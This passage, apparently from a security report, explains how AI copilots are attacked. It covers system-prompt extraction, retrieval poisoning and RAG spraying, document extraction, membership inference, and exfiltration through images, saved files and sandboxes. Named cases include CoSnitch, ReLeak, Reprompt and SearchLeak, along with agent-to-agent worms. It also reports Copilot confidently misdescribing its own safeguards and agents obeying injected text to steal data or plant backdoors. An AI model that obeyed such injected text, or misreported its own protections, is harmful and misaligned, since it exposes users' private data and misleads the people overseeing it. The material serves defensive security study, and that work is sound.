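Many developers regard the system prompt as an asset. Of 7,165 apps that Hui and colleagues examined on Poe, 55% kept theirs confidential. For a small app, the prompt may be most of the product, and someone who extracts it can build a copy. Alibaba and Baidu, two of the platforms in Yang and colleagues' study, classed prompt leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Zheng and colleagues see extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack, which gives developers a security reason to resist it as well as a commercial one.

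OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. On this view, the harm comes from what developers put in the prompt. One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the model enforces the limit, a customer might persuade it to ignore the limit, even without seeing the prompt. Reading the prompt gains the customer little if the bank's payment software enforces the limit. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application.

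The evidence favours OWASP's position on security, because no tested defence guarantees secrecy and moving a key out of the prompt protects it even if the whole prompt leaks. The travel-planning developer could have kept the map key in the software that calls the map service, where the model would never read it. Similarly, telling a copilot not to show salaries to junior staff is a poor substitute for setting permissions on the salary sheet.

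Extracting a prompt can still help an attacker even when developers follow OWASP's advice. A model needs descriptions of its tools to use them, and an attacker can learn from those descriptions even if they contain no secrets. Hardening the prompt is therefore still worth some effort, and it can also delay a competitor. But a leaked prompt should not cause the developer to lose control of any data.

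Some developers publish their prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began releasing Grok's after unauthorised changes to its prompt led to political censorship in one case and racially charged statements in another. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, quoted by Willison, wrote that the company deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do.

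Published prompts can be incomplete. Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for antisemitic posts by Grok did not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt did not mention. The model explained how the tool worked and said that its full instructions included further sections on memory, past chats, web search and file creation. If the model described them correctly, those unpublished sections would tell an attacker the most about what the assistant can read and do.

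## How attackers work out what a copilot retrieves and where data goes

To steal data through a copilot, an attacker also needs to know how the software around the model behaves. Before emailing the employee, the stranger in the leave example would want to know five things:

| What the attacker needs to know | Where it becomes visible |
|---|---|
| Which sources the copilot searches | The vendor's documentation |
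| What makes it retrieve a particular text | Citations in answers, and trials with test documents |
| Which tools it can call | Documentation, an extracted system prompt, or the copilot's answers about itself |
| How it displays links and pictures | Trials on the attacker's own account |
| Which outside addresses the display may contact | Security rules that the site sends to each user's browser |

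Little about what a copilot retrieves and where it can send data is secret. Vendors have to tell customers what a copilot can read. Any user can also read the content security policy that limited where EchoLeak could send data, because the site has to send the policy to the browser, which enforces it. Ravia published the policy's full list of permitted addresses.

An attacker who subscribes to the same product can investigate the rest by sending test emails to their own mailbox, asking ordinary questions, and seeing which emails the answers cite. The victim's company cannot detect these tests because they don't involve its systems. But the attacker still has to guess what the employee's mailbox contains and what she will ask.

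### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Researchers at Varonis, a security company, developed the attack by questioning the assistant. They wanted a link that would run a prompt of their choice as soon as someone opened it. A link could already fill in the text box, but the user still had to press Enter.

When the researchers asked how to remove that step, Copilot answered that prompts could not run without the user's intent. They kept asking why, wording each question as a natural follow-up. They also asked how links were structured and what happened when the page loaded with text already in the box. Copilot gave a technical reason for each refusal, which narrowed the search. In one of these explanations, it disclosed an undocumented option in the web address, along with the option's history and the protections that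 supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with that option, and the prompt ran automatically. Varonis calls this method meta-hacking.

The victim had to click the link, so this was not a zero-click attack. It was a direct injection when classified by channel, because the attacker's text arrived in the user's turn. Training a model to give its user's instructions priority over outside text would not help here, because the model would treat the attacker's prompt as the user's.

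The prompt could use any account the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, as well as past chats. In tests, Copilot retrieved the full text of emails, including one that contained a password. The prompt then made Copilot put the data into a web address and summarise the page at that address. Copilot fetched the page as it would any other, and the researchers' server recorded the address with the data in it. EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to load a picture, but here Copilot fetched the address itself, so a policy on what the browser may load could not have stopped the attack. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab.

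The researchers also found a way to alter Copilot's memory, the store of preferences it uses in later chats. They hid instructions in a web page, and when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page, it saved the attacker's text as a memory. That text influenced every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing a password did not remove it. In one demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot present a known software vulnerability as harmless.

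Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives Microsoft's severity score as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

The enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected, according to UNU's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, although a separate flaw called SearchLeak had affected it earlier in the year. A company could still be exposed if its staff connected accounts containing work data to the consumer version. In Alger's *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (2026), Lior Adar, who wrote the Varonis report, advises companies to find out which assistants their employees use, including unapproved ones.

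### Why a model's account of itself needs testing

Copilot's explanation was only partly true. The undocumented option existed, but the protections that had supposedly disabled it did not stop the researchers' link. Copilot's tone did not help distinguish the true part from the false part. Privacy Guides' *Windows Copilot Hacks Itself to Steal Your Data in a Single Click* notes that Copilot's responses expressed extreme confidence throughout that nobody could exploit the flaw.

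A language model cannot inspect the software around it unless a tool lets it. It can describe that software from material in its context window, such as tool descriptions, or from its training data, which may be out of date. If neither contains the answer, it can still produce a plausible guess that reads much like a fact. Varonis does not identify the source of Copilot's information. Microsoft may once have disabled the option and later restored it by accident, or the model may have invented the protections. Models fairly often invent details when they describe themselves. In the JustAsk experiments, 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer.

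The conversation therefore gave the researchers only a lead, and they had to open the link to confirm it. Unreliable leads can still be valuable to an attacker who can test them cheaply. If only one in ten of a copilot's claims about its own weaknesses were true, and the claims were independent, an attacker who tested 20 would find at least one real weakness with probability

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

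A company checking its own security, by contrast, needs to be right about every feature, so it cannot rely on the copilot's answer that one is switched off. CoSnitch does not show how often this kind of questioning works, because researchers rarely publish conversations that revealed nothing useful.

### How ranking decides whether hostile text is read

The CoSnitch link put the attacker's prompt directly into the chat, but retrieval first has to select an injection hidden in an email. Retrieval commonly ranks texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

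Software often divides a long document into chunks and computes an embedding for each. Suppose an email has chunks $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and retrieval returns the best $K$ chunks for a question $q$. If the $K$th-best chunk from other documents has similarity $s_K(q)$, at least one chunk of the email reaches the context window when

$$\max_j\ \text{sim}(q,c_j)>s_K(q)$$

The email needs only one chunk that outranks the competing text. Adding a chunk on another subject cannot lower the email's highest score for any question, and it can raise that score for questions on the added subject.

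A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the employee's question about leave has the embedding (24, 7) and her question about expenses has (7, 24). A chunk about leave has the embedding (1, 0), and one about expenses has (0, 1). The leave chunk's similarity to the leave question is 24/25, or 0.96, but to the expenses question it is only 7/25, or 0.28.

| The stranger's email | Leave question | Expenses question |
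|---|---|---|
| Covers leave only | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Covers both subjects in one chunk, at (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Covers the subjects in separate chunks | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the copilot selects only chunks with a similarity above 0.9, it reads the first email only when the employee asks about leave. It never reads the second, because mixing the subjects in one embedding weakens the match with both questions. It reads part of the third whichever question she asks.

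Ravia uses the term "RAG spraying" for spreading hostile text across many subjects, either in many emails or in one long email that the software splits into chunks. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering questions from retrieved documents. An attacker could instead research the victim and write an email about what she is likely to ask, but Ravia expects the copilot to retrieve such an email relatively rarely. Aim's researchers used one long email and repeated their instructions under each subject, so any chunk the copilot retrieved could carry the attack.

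The researchers had also considered a more precise method, covering the embedding space evenly with altered copies of a text. Small changes to the characters in a text can move its embedding a long way while leaving it readable to a language model. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than that between two unrelated phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. But an attacker would need to know which embedding model the copilot uses. The researchers did not know this for Copilot, and ordinary office subjects worked well enough.

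Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured the effect of such preparation. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For every question they planted one hostile text, unrelated to the question, that instructed the model to answer "Yes" to everything. They then checked whether the text appeared among the five best matches. Without preparation, it never did.

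The researchers then had a program search for a short string of tokens to put in front of the text. The program tried thousands of random strings, kept the 20% most similar to the question, and made their tokens more likely to appear in the next round. In seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the text retrieved almost every time. Preparing one could cost as little as 21 cents.

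The size of a collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but how closely the competing documents matched the question did. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document averaged a similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A company with several good documents about leave is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with none.

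Chang and colleagues also tested a complete attack, in which a user asked a group of AI agents to summarise emails on a common subject. One planted email made GPT-4o steal login keys in over 80% of trials. However, the program prepares each string for a particular question, which a real attacker would have to guess. It also needs access to the embedding model, or a good substitute. Strings prepared with a small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embeddings, while strings prepared with OpenAI's embeddings had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

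An attacker can also look for a hub, a single embedding that is close to those of many different questions. Hubs occur naturally in embeddings with many dimensions, but deliberate ones can be far stronger. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes an image search in which one altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

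Such extreme popularity makes hubs easier to detect. *When Global Gating Is Enough* describes a check that compares each new document with a set of sample questions before adding it to the index. Pathak (2026) reports that it caught at least 92% of effective hubs across the range of settings, and all of them at the most important setting, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary documents. The check may not stop RAG spraying, because each chunk of a sprayed email can be close to only one subject.

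### Extracting documents by asking questions

An attacker who can question an assistant directly may try to copy the documents it searches. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks on collections of medical conversations, company emails, fiction and encyclopedia entries. Most of the attacks use both text that steers the search and a command to reproduce the results.

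The researchers scored the search separately, as the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total retrieved, including repeats. For example, if 100 queries return three documents each and 183 of the 300 are different, the score is 61%. They also tested a filter that discards documents with low similarity to the query, and a change to each attack that made its queries differ more from one another. The scores are averages over the four collections:

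| How the attack writes its queries | No defence | No defence, more varied queries | Filter | Filter, more varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Tokens chosen to match random embeddings | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| Tokens chosen to reach unexplored embeddings (DGEA) | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
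| Text that builds on documents already found (CopyBreak) | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Natural questions (IKEA) | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% | 36.5% |

DGEA explored most widely when there was no defence, but its queries are not natural language and match the documents poorly, so the filter removed much of what they found. IKEA asks natural questions like those of genuine users. Its score was higher with the filter, probably because the filter removed repeats from the total, so the increase does not mean that IKEA found more documents. A strict enough filter stopped nearly all the attacks but also discarded documents that genuine users needed.

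To extract a document, an attacker has to get the model to reveal it as well as find it. Qi and colleagues found that explicit commands produced the closest copies, but a classifier that screened queries blocked most of them. IKEA, which gives no such command, largely avoided the classifier but got paraphrases instead of copies. Telling the model to summarise also sharply reduced copying. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, it cut the overlap in wording between answers and documents from 100% to about 4% for the random-token attack. But a summary can still reveal a diagnosis or a salary, and none of the four defences tested gave complete protection.

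### Testing whether a document is in the index

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a document tries to find out whether an assistant's index contains it. That fact alone can be sensitive. For example, an outsider with a draft merger agreement might want to know whether a company holds a copy. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the assistant tends to answer better when it can retrieve the document, so an attacker can use the quality of its answers to infer whether the document is in the index.

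*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MEntA that uses this principle. A language model writes a summary of the document and five questions about different parts of it, and the attacker sends each question with the summary. Another model then checks whether the document implies any statement in the answer. This works better than comparing wording because, for example, a document that gives a dose of 500 mg twice a day implies an answer of 1 g a day, even though the wording differs.

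For a document $D$ and a set of questions $Q_D$, the score is

$$\text{MIA}(D)=\frac{1}{|Q_D|}\sum_{q\in Q_D}\big(I_{\text{ent}}(q)-I_{\text{idk}}(q)\big)$$

where $I_{\text{ent}}(q)$ is 1 if the document implies a statement in the answer and $I_{\text{idk}}(q)$ is 1 if the assistant answers that it does not know. Both are otherwise 0. If the document supports four answers and the assistant does not know the fifth, the score is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. With one supported answer, three "don't know" answers and one unsupported answer, it is −0.4.

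The researchers tested four small open models on three collections, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 left out. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen indexed document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and MEntA scored between 0.757 and 0.991. At a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of absent documents as indexed, it recognised between 31% and 91% of the indexed ones.

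Even the best of these results would leave an attacker unsure about rare documents. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 contracts and the company holds ten of them. MEntA would correctly flag about nine of the ten but also wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of its positive results would be wrong.

These questions are hard to detect because they resemble normal use. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for suspicious queries, it caught about 6% of MEntA's. A detector based on similarity caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless queries. *E-MIA* (2026) describes a related attack that turns a document's details into four types of natural-looking exam question.

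*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) shows that attacks on assistants that retrieve worked examples to guide their answers can succeed with a paraphrase instead of the exact text. A defence that combined several prompts substantially reduced the leakage from the stronger of the paper's two attacks.

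### What per-user limits change

Document extraction and membership inference both require an attacker to query a system that searches the target documents. Per-user data segregation prevents this when the attacker doesn't have access to those documents. For example, a colleague without access to the salary sheet can ask the copilot about it repeatedly, but retrieval will never add the sheet to the context window.

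The limits give much less protection to a shared collection. A customer-service assistant may answer every customer from the same index, so the software has no permission differences to enforce. The company may be happy for customers to learn individual facts from that index but not to copy all of it. Overshared company files create a similar risk, because employees can extract anything the company has mistakenly allowed them to read.

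An injection also avoids the limit by having the victim's copilot do the search. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) notes that the attacker gained no permissions beyond the victim's own, which covered email, files and calendar. The injected prompt could also specify what to search for, such as messages containing passwords, so the attacker did not have to wait for the victim to ask a related question.

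An attacker who hijacks a session would need to extract even less for membership inference. The answer is only a yes or a no, so a one-bit signal, such as whether the assistant used a particular tool, would be enough to reveal that the merger agreement exists.

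## How an injected prompt reaches other tools, systems and outside servers

An injection directly controls only the text that the model writes. To steal a file or alter a calendar, an attacker has to make the model write something that other software acts on, and that software must have permissions the attacker lacks. How far an injected prompt reaches therefore depends on which programs read the model's output, what those programs are allowed to do, and what reads their output in turn. These links form a graph, with an arrow from each component to every component it can influence.

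### The graph for the leave question

In the leave example, the stranger's email enters the context window when the employee asks her question. If the model follows the hostile instructions, a copilot with the usual tools gives it these routes:

| Component | What the model's output can make it do | Whose rights it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's browser | Request pictures from permitted sites | The employee's |
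| The search tool | Read her mail, files and chats | The employee's |
| The file tool | Save a document in company storage | The employee's |
| The code sandbox | Run a program on data from the chat | The sandbox's own |
| The calendar | Send an invitation to a colleague | The employee's |

Some arrows lead back to the model. Search results return to the context window, so an injection that arrives with only the leave policy beside it can search for the salary sheet and then use what it finds. Other arrows lead beyond the copilot's own tools. Let $A_0$ contain only the model, and let

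$$A_{k+1}=A_k\cup\{y:\text{some }x\in A_k\text{ can influence }y\}$$

In the example, $A_1$ adds the five components in the table. $A_2$ adds the servers that the browser contacts, the background services that process new files, and the colleague's mailbox. $A_3$ adds the colleague's copilot, which searches that mailbox. When a step adds nothing new, the set contains everything the prompt could reach.

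That set is an upper limit, because a filter or a refusal may still stop a particular attempt. To steal data, the attacker needs a path from the data to the model and another from the model to a place the attacker can observe. One complete path is enough, so the company has to know about every arrow, including those its vendor creates by adding a feature.

### Ways out

An exfiltration channel is any route by which data leaves for a place the attacker can observe. Most of the channels that researchers have found in Copilot work in the same way: the model puts the data into a web address, and something then requests that address from the attacker's server. The channels differ in what makes the request:

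- The user's browser may request a picture while it displays the answer, as in EchoLeak.
- The copilot may fetch a page itself, as in CoSnitch.
- The vendor's background services may follow a link inside a saved file.
- A program in the code sandbox may contact the server directly.
- The user may click a link.

Each safeguard covers only some of these. A content security policy, for example, restricts only the browser.

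Microsoft and other developers already block the obvious routes. According to SoylentNews, Copilot isn't allowed to submit web forms or send emails on its own, so attackers use the formatting of its answers instead. Copilot's safeguards also restrict requests to outside sites but not to Microsoft's own, so in many attacks, such as EchoLeak, attackers look for a Microsoft service that will forward a request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a different route through Copilot's preview of web code, which Microsoft has also patched.

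A list of permitted sites can also go out of date. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) surveys 36 studies and incidents, including ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and no check confirmed who currently owned it. Anyone could buy the domain for $5 and receive customer records there.

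### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, which the same team found when it was called Aim Labs, before Cato Networks bought its parent company in September 2025.

All three attacks start with an email to an employee, who does not have to open it. When she asks Copilot an ordinary work question and retrieval selects the email, Copilot follows the instructions in it, finds confidential information that she has permission to read, and sends it out. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests rather than blunt commands. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop any of the three attacks.

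The first way to get data out used an image. Copilot put the confidential information into the image's address and included the image in its answer. The browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then requested that address from the attacker's server, which received the data. The attack worked because Bing was on the list of permitted sites and nothing checked where Bing would forward the request.

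The second route for the data was a document. Copilot can create files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. The injection made it save a file containing a link with the stolen data in the address. Microsoft's background services requested the link when they processed the new file. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in their tests the data left one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document.

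That delay makes the leak hard to connect with its cause, because the employee may have closed the chat by then. The request also comes from Microsoft's servers, so it would not pass through a firewall on the company's own network. The attack used the employee's permission to save files and the background services' permission to contact outside sites. Nothing checked the model's links for private data before those services followed them.

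The third exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers found a way around this restriction. The injection used the model's permission to run code, and the researchers' program sent the data straight to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, although Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those products.

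| Exit | Identifier | What contacted the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture in the answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing | 15 November |
| Link in a saved document | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background services | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | The program in the sandbox | 17 September |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and roughly 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two. Each exit worked independently, so an attacker could still have used either of the others after the September patch. Cato did not demonstrate all three in a single attack. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

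Cato's researchers used AI agents to find these routes. Under human direction, the agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, much as Varonis' researchers had done by hand when they questioned Copilot for CoSnitch. With automation, it takes less work for vendors to find such routes before release and for attackers to find them afterwards.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

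Two attacks from earlier in 2026 arrived in a link instead of an email. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. As in CoSnitch, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine site, and the link ran the attacker's prompt. Copilot then requested a page from the attacker's server and included personal data in the page's address.

Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it applied only to the first request. When the prompt had Copilot repeat the action, the second request included the data. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check for the sake of speed.

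Each reply from the server could then contain another instruction for Copilot to follow, based on what the earlier ones had revealed. If the first answers showed that the victim worked in a particular industry, for example, the server could ask for more sensitive details about it. An investigator with only the original link could not tell what the attacker had taken. The researchers obtained the victim's name, location and details from past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), and the attack continued after the victim closed the chat.

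The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. That flaw did not put business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot at risk. In June, however, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a similar attack on the business product. Dor Yardeni of Varonis told eSecurityPlanet that Reprompt and SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) both relied on a Copilot link containing an injection (*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

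SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* divides the attack into three steps. First, the link made Copilot search the victim's data, such as email, and put what it found into the address of a picture. Second, the browser requested that picture before Microsoft's protection took effect. Microsoft's software normally wrapped Copilot's output so that the browser would treat it as plain text, but only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. Third, the request went to Bing's image search, which the page's policy permitted, and Bing contacted the attacker's server.

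Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June. By 20 August, Cato had reported another leak through Bing, and this one needed no click. Antipov describes the two channels as similar. Either the June patch left part of Bing's forwarding in place, or Cato found another way to use that forwarding.

In all these attacks, the model treated an attacker's text as a legitimate request. Microsoft's patches blocked the reported routes but did not correct that mistake. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair criticism of the model, since an email could still control Copilot 18 months after Aim's first report. But the patches deserve more credit, because an injected prompt cannot steal data without a way to send it out.

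The difficulty is that closing exits one at a time becomes less reliable as their number grows. If a copilot has $n$ possible exits and each is secure with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all of them are secure with probability

$$0.95^n$$

That is about 86% for three exits, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. Copilot has gained abilities since EchoLeak, and ReLeak used two of them, saving files and running code, as exits.

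### The stages of a longer attack

A leak can be the end of an attack or one step in it. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, on the model of the "kill chains" that security teams use to describe intrusions:

| Stage | What happens | In the leave example |
|---|---|---|
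| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context window | Copilot retrieves the stranger's email |
| Privilege escalation | The model sets aside a restriction | It follows an instruction that it should have ignored |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt has the model examine what it can reach | It lists files about pay |
| Persistence | The hostile text survives to act again | The email stays in the mailbox, or its text enters the copilot's memory |
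| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Copilot keeps returning to a page that the stranger edits |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, application or person | A colleague's copilot reads a document that the first one saved |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The salary figures leave the company |

Reconnaissance comes third here, although it comes first in an ordinary intrusion. An attacker can put an injection on a web page without knowing which assistant will read it. The injected prompt can then have the model find out what files and tools are available. An attacker who has already studied the product can skip this stage.

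The paper distinguishes two kinds of persistence. Injected text in an email or document acts again only when retrieval selects it, while text in the assistant's memory, as in CoSnitch, does not depend on retrieval. Command and control requires some form of persistence and an assistant that fetches outside pages. Only two of the 36 cases achieved command and control through prompts alone. In one, from October 2024, a researcher's injection stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep collecting new commands from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other was Reprompt, which lasted only as long as the victim's session.

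The number of stages per attack rose over time:

| Period | Cases | Four stages or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |

These figures add up to 22 attacks with at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives 21. No attack had more than five.

Brodt and colleagues see this as evidence that attacks are becoming more sophisticated. Part of the rise comes from how they count stages. They count EchoLeak as persistent, for instance, because the email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. By that standard, any attack on an assistant that searches stored messages is persistent, however simple it is. If they didn't count this as persistence, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages. They also chose prominent cases, and researchers gain more attention by publishing something new and elaborate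 than by repeating an old attack. The increase in lateral movement is more informative. It occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then.

The order of the stages is also loose. In Brodt and colleagues' scheme, attackers can skip or combine them, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats them as optional labels with no required order. Privilege escalation is often unnecessary against a copilot, since it routinely searches mail and creates documents. The scheme is most useful as a checklist. A company that has considered only the first and last stages may have overlooked what its copilot stores in memory and which other systems read its files.

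### Ways onward

The survey includes several attacks that used an assistant to reach something beyond the data in its context window. In each, the assistant used a permission it legitimately had, and no check tied that use to the person whose text had prompted it.

| Attack | Where the hostile text was | Right borrowed | Check missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | A message in a public channel | The user's access to private channels | Whether a public message should affect the handling of private ones |
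| IdentityMesh (2025) | A report on GitHub | The user's access to Gmail | Whether a task on GitHub needed the user's mail |
| AgentFlayer (2025) | A ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work | A programming assistant's access to credentials | Whether the ticket's author could direct the assistant to use them |
| GitHub Copilot (2025) | Code, a report or a web page | The assistant's ability to change files and run code | Whether the user had approved the change or the code |
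| Google Assistant (2025) | A calendar invitation | Control of other apps and household devices | Whether the user had asked for the action |

The IdentityMesh attack targeted Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. The assistant could act on every site where the user had signed in. GitHub and Gmail have separate accounts and permissions, and neither gave the other any access. But because the assistant could act on both, someone who could post a report on GitHub could reach the user's mail and send phishing messages from it.

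Stolen credentials can give an attacker access to more systems, because they work without the assistant. SearchLeak could obtain the one-time codes that some services email to users who are signing in. Such a code usually expires within minutes and is useless without the password, but an attacker who already has the password, perhaps from an earlier breach, could request a code and have the copilot fetch it. A password or access key in an email is worse, since it may work for months. Patching the copilot does not cancel leaked credentials, so the company also has to identify and replace those the assistant could read.

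An injected prompt can reach a programmer's computer through a programming assistant, because these assistants run code. In August 2025 a researcher showed that text in a repository, a report or a web page could lead GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code on the programmer's machine. Similar attacks worked against two other assistants, Cursor and Devin. A web page led Devin to install Sliver, a program for controlling computers remotely.

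Once such a program is running, the attack no longer depends on the model, so a better-trained model cannot stop it by refusing. Brodt and colleagues found that most attacks that achieved code execution switched to conventional tools of this kind for persistence and control. The malware has the same rights as the account that ran the code. On a programmer's laptop, that account often has access to source code, saved keys and the tools for publishing software.

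A sandbox is meant to prevent this with two separate boundaries, one between programs and the network and one between programs and the host machine. ReLeak broke the network boundary, which was enough to send out data Copilot had already retrieved but did not give Cato control of Microsoft's servers. A program that broke the host boundary could potentially reach whatever the host machine can reach, so the possible damage from the two failures differs.

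An attack can also travel through the assistant's ordinary work. The security company Trail of Bits planted instructions in a GitHub report, and GitHub Copilot used its permission to propose changes to add a backdoor to the project's code. Code review was the check against this, but a reviewer could miss the backdoor because it came in a plausible change from a trusted tool. The attack didn't need to send anything to an outside server, because the project's own release process would deliver the backdoor to everyone who installed the software.

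The attack on Google Assistant reached physical devices. An invitation in the victim's calendar contained instructions that could make the assistant operate smart home equipment or start a Zoom video call to watch the victim. Some of the instructions took effect only later, when the user gave an ordinary reply. This technique, called delayed tool invocation, gets around a rule that the assistant may not call new tools while processing outside text, because the assistant is responding to its user when it makes the call. Embrace The Red describes the same technique in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

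### Spread from one assistant to another

If one assistant's output becomes another's input, an injection can copy itself. The first demonstration, in March 2024, was a worm called Morris II, which attacked assistants that read and answer email. An email containing hostile instructions entered the victim's mail database. When the assistant later retrieved that email to write a message, the instructions made the assistant steal data and copy the instructions into the outgoing message. The recipient's assistant could then do the same.

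Later researchers spread injected prompts through other connections. Prompt Infection, from October 2024, passed instructions between agents in a single system. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread among programming assistants through shared code repositories. ZombieAgent, from January 2026, copied its instructions and also used ChatGPT's memory, so they could persist in one account while spreading to others.

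Whether such a worm grows depends on two numbers. Suppose that each hijacked assistant delivers the text to $m$ others, and that each of these retrieves it and obeys with probability $p$. The average number of new hijackings per assistant is

$$r=mp$$

With 40 recipients and a probability of 2%, $r$ is 0.8. Each round is smaller than the last, and the worm hijacks an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, assistants in total. At 5%, $r$ is 2, and the fifth round alone adds about 32. Training that lowers $p$ only slightly can therefore stop an outbreak, even if it would not stop an attacker who can repeatedly target one person.

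This calculation treats each assistant's response as independent, but thousands of companies use the same copilot, with the same model and filters. An email that works against one is likely to work against many others, so $p$ may be close to zero for most texts and very high for a few. The vendor can also patch every copy at once, so a long outbreak in a single product is less likely than with a conventional worm.

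In the leave example, Microsoft lets Copilot only draft an Outlook message, so the employee has a chance to notice strange text before she sends it. Saved documents don't go through that step, so if the copilot writes the stranger's instructions into a summary of leave rules in a shared folder, a colleague's copilot may retrieve the summary the next time the colleague asks about leave.

The copy may also look more trustworthy than the original. Software could have labelled the stranger's email as external, but the summary came from inside the company, under the employee's name. A copilot that gave colleagues' files more weight than outside mail would now favour the attacker's text. To prevent this, the software would have to apply the same external label to anything the model wrote after reading the email.

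The Morris II paper proposes comparing an assistant's outputs with its inputs and blocking text that copies itself. Brodt and colleagues judge this easy to install but hard to maintain, because attackers can change how the copy looks. The check also works only after the first assistant has followed the injected prompt.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

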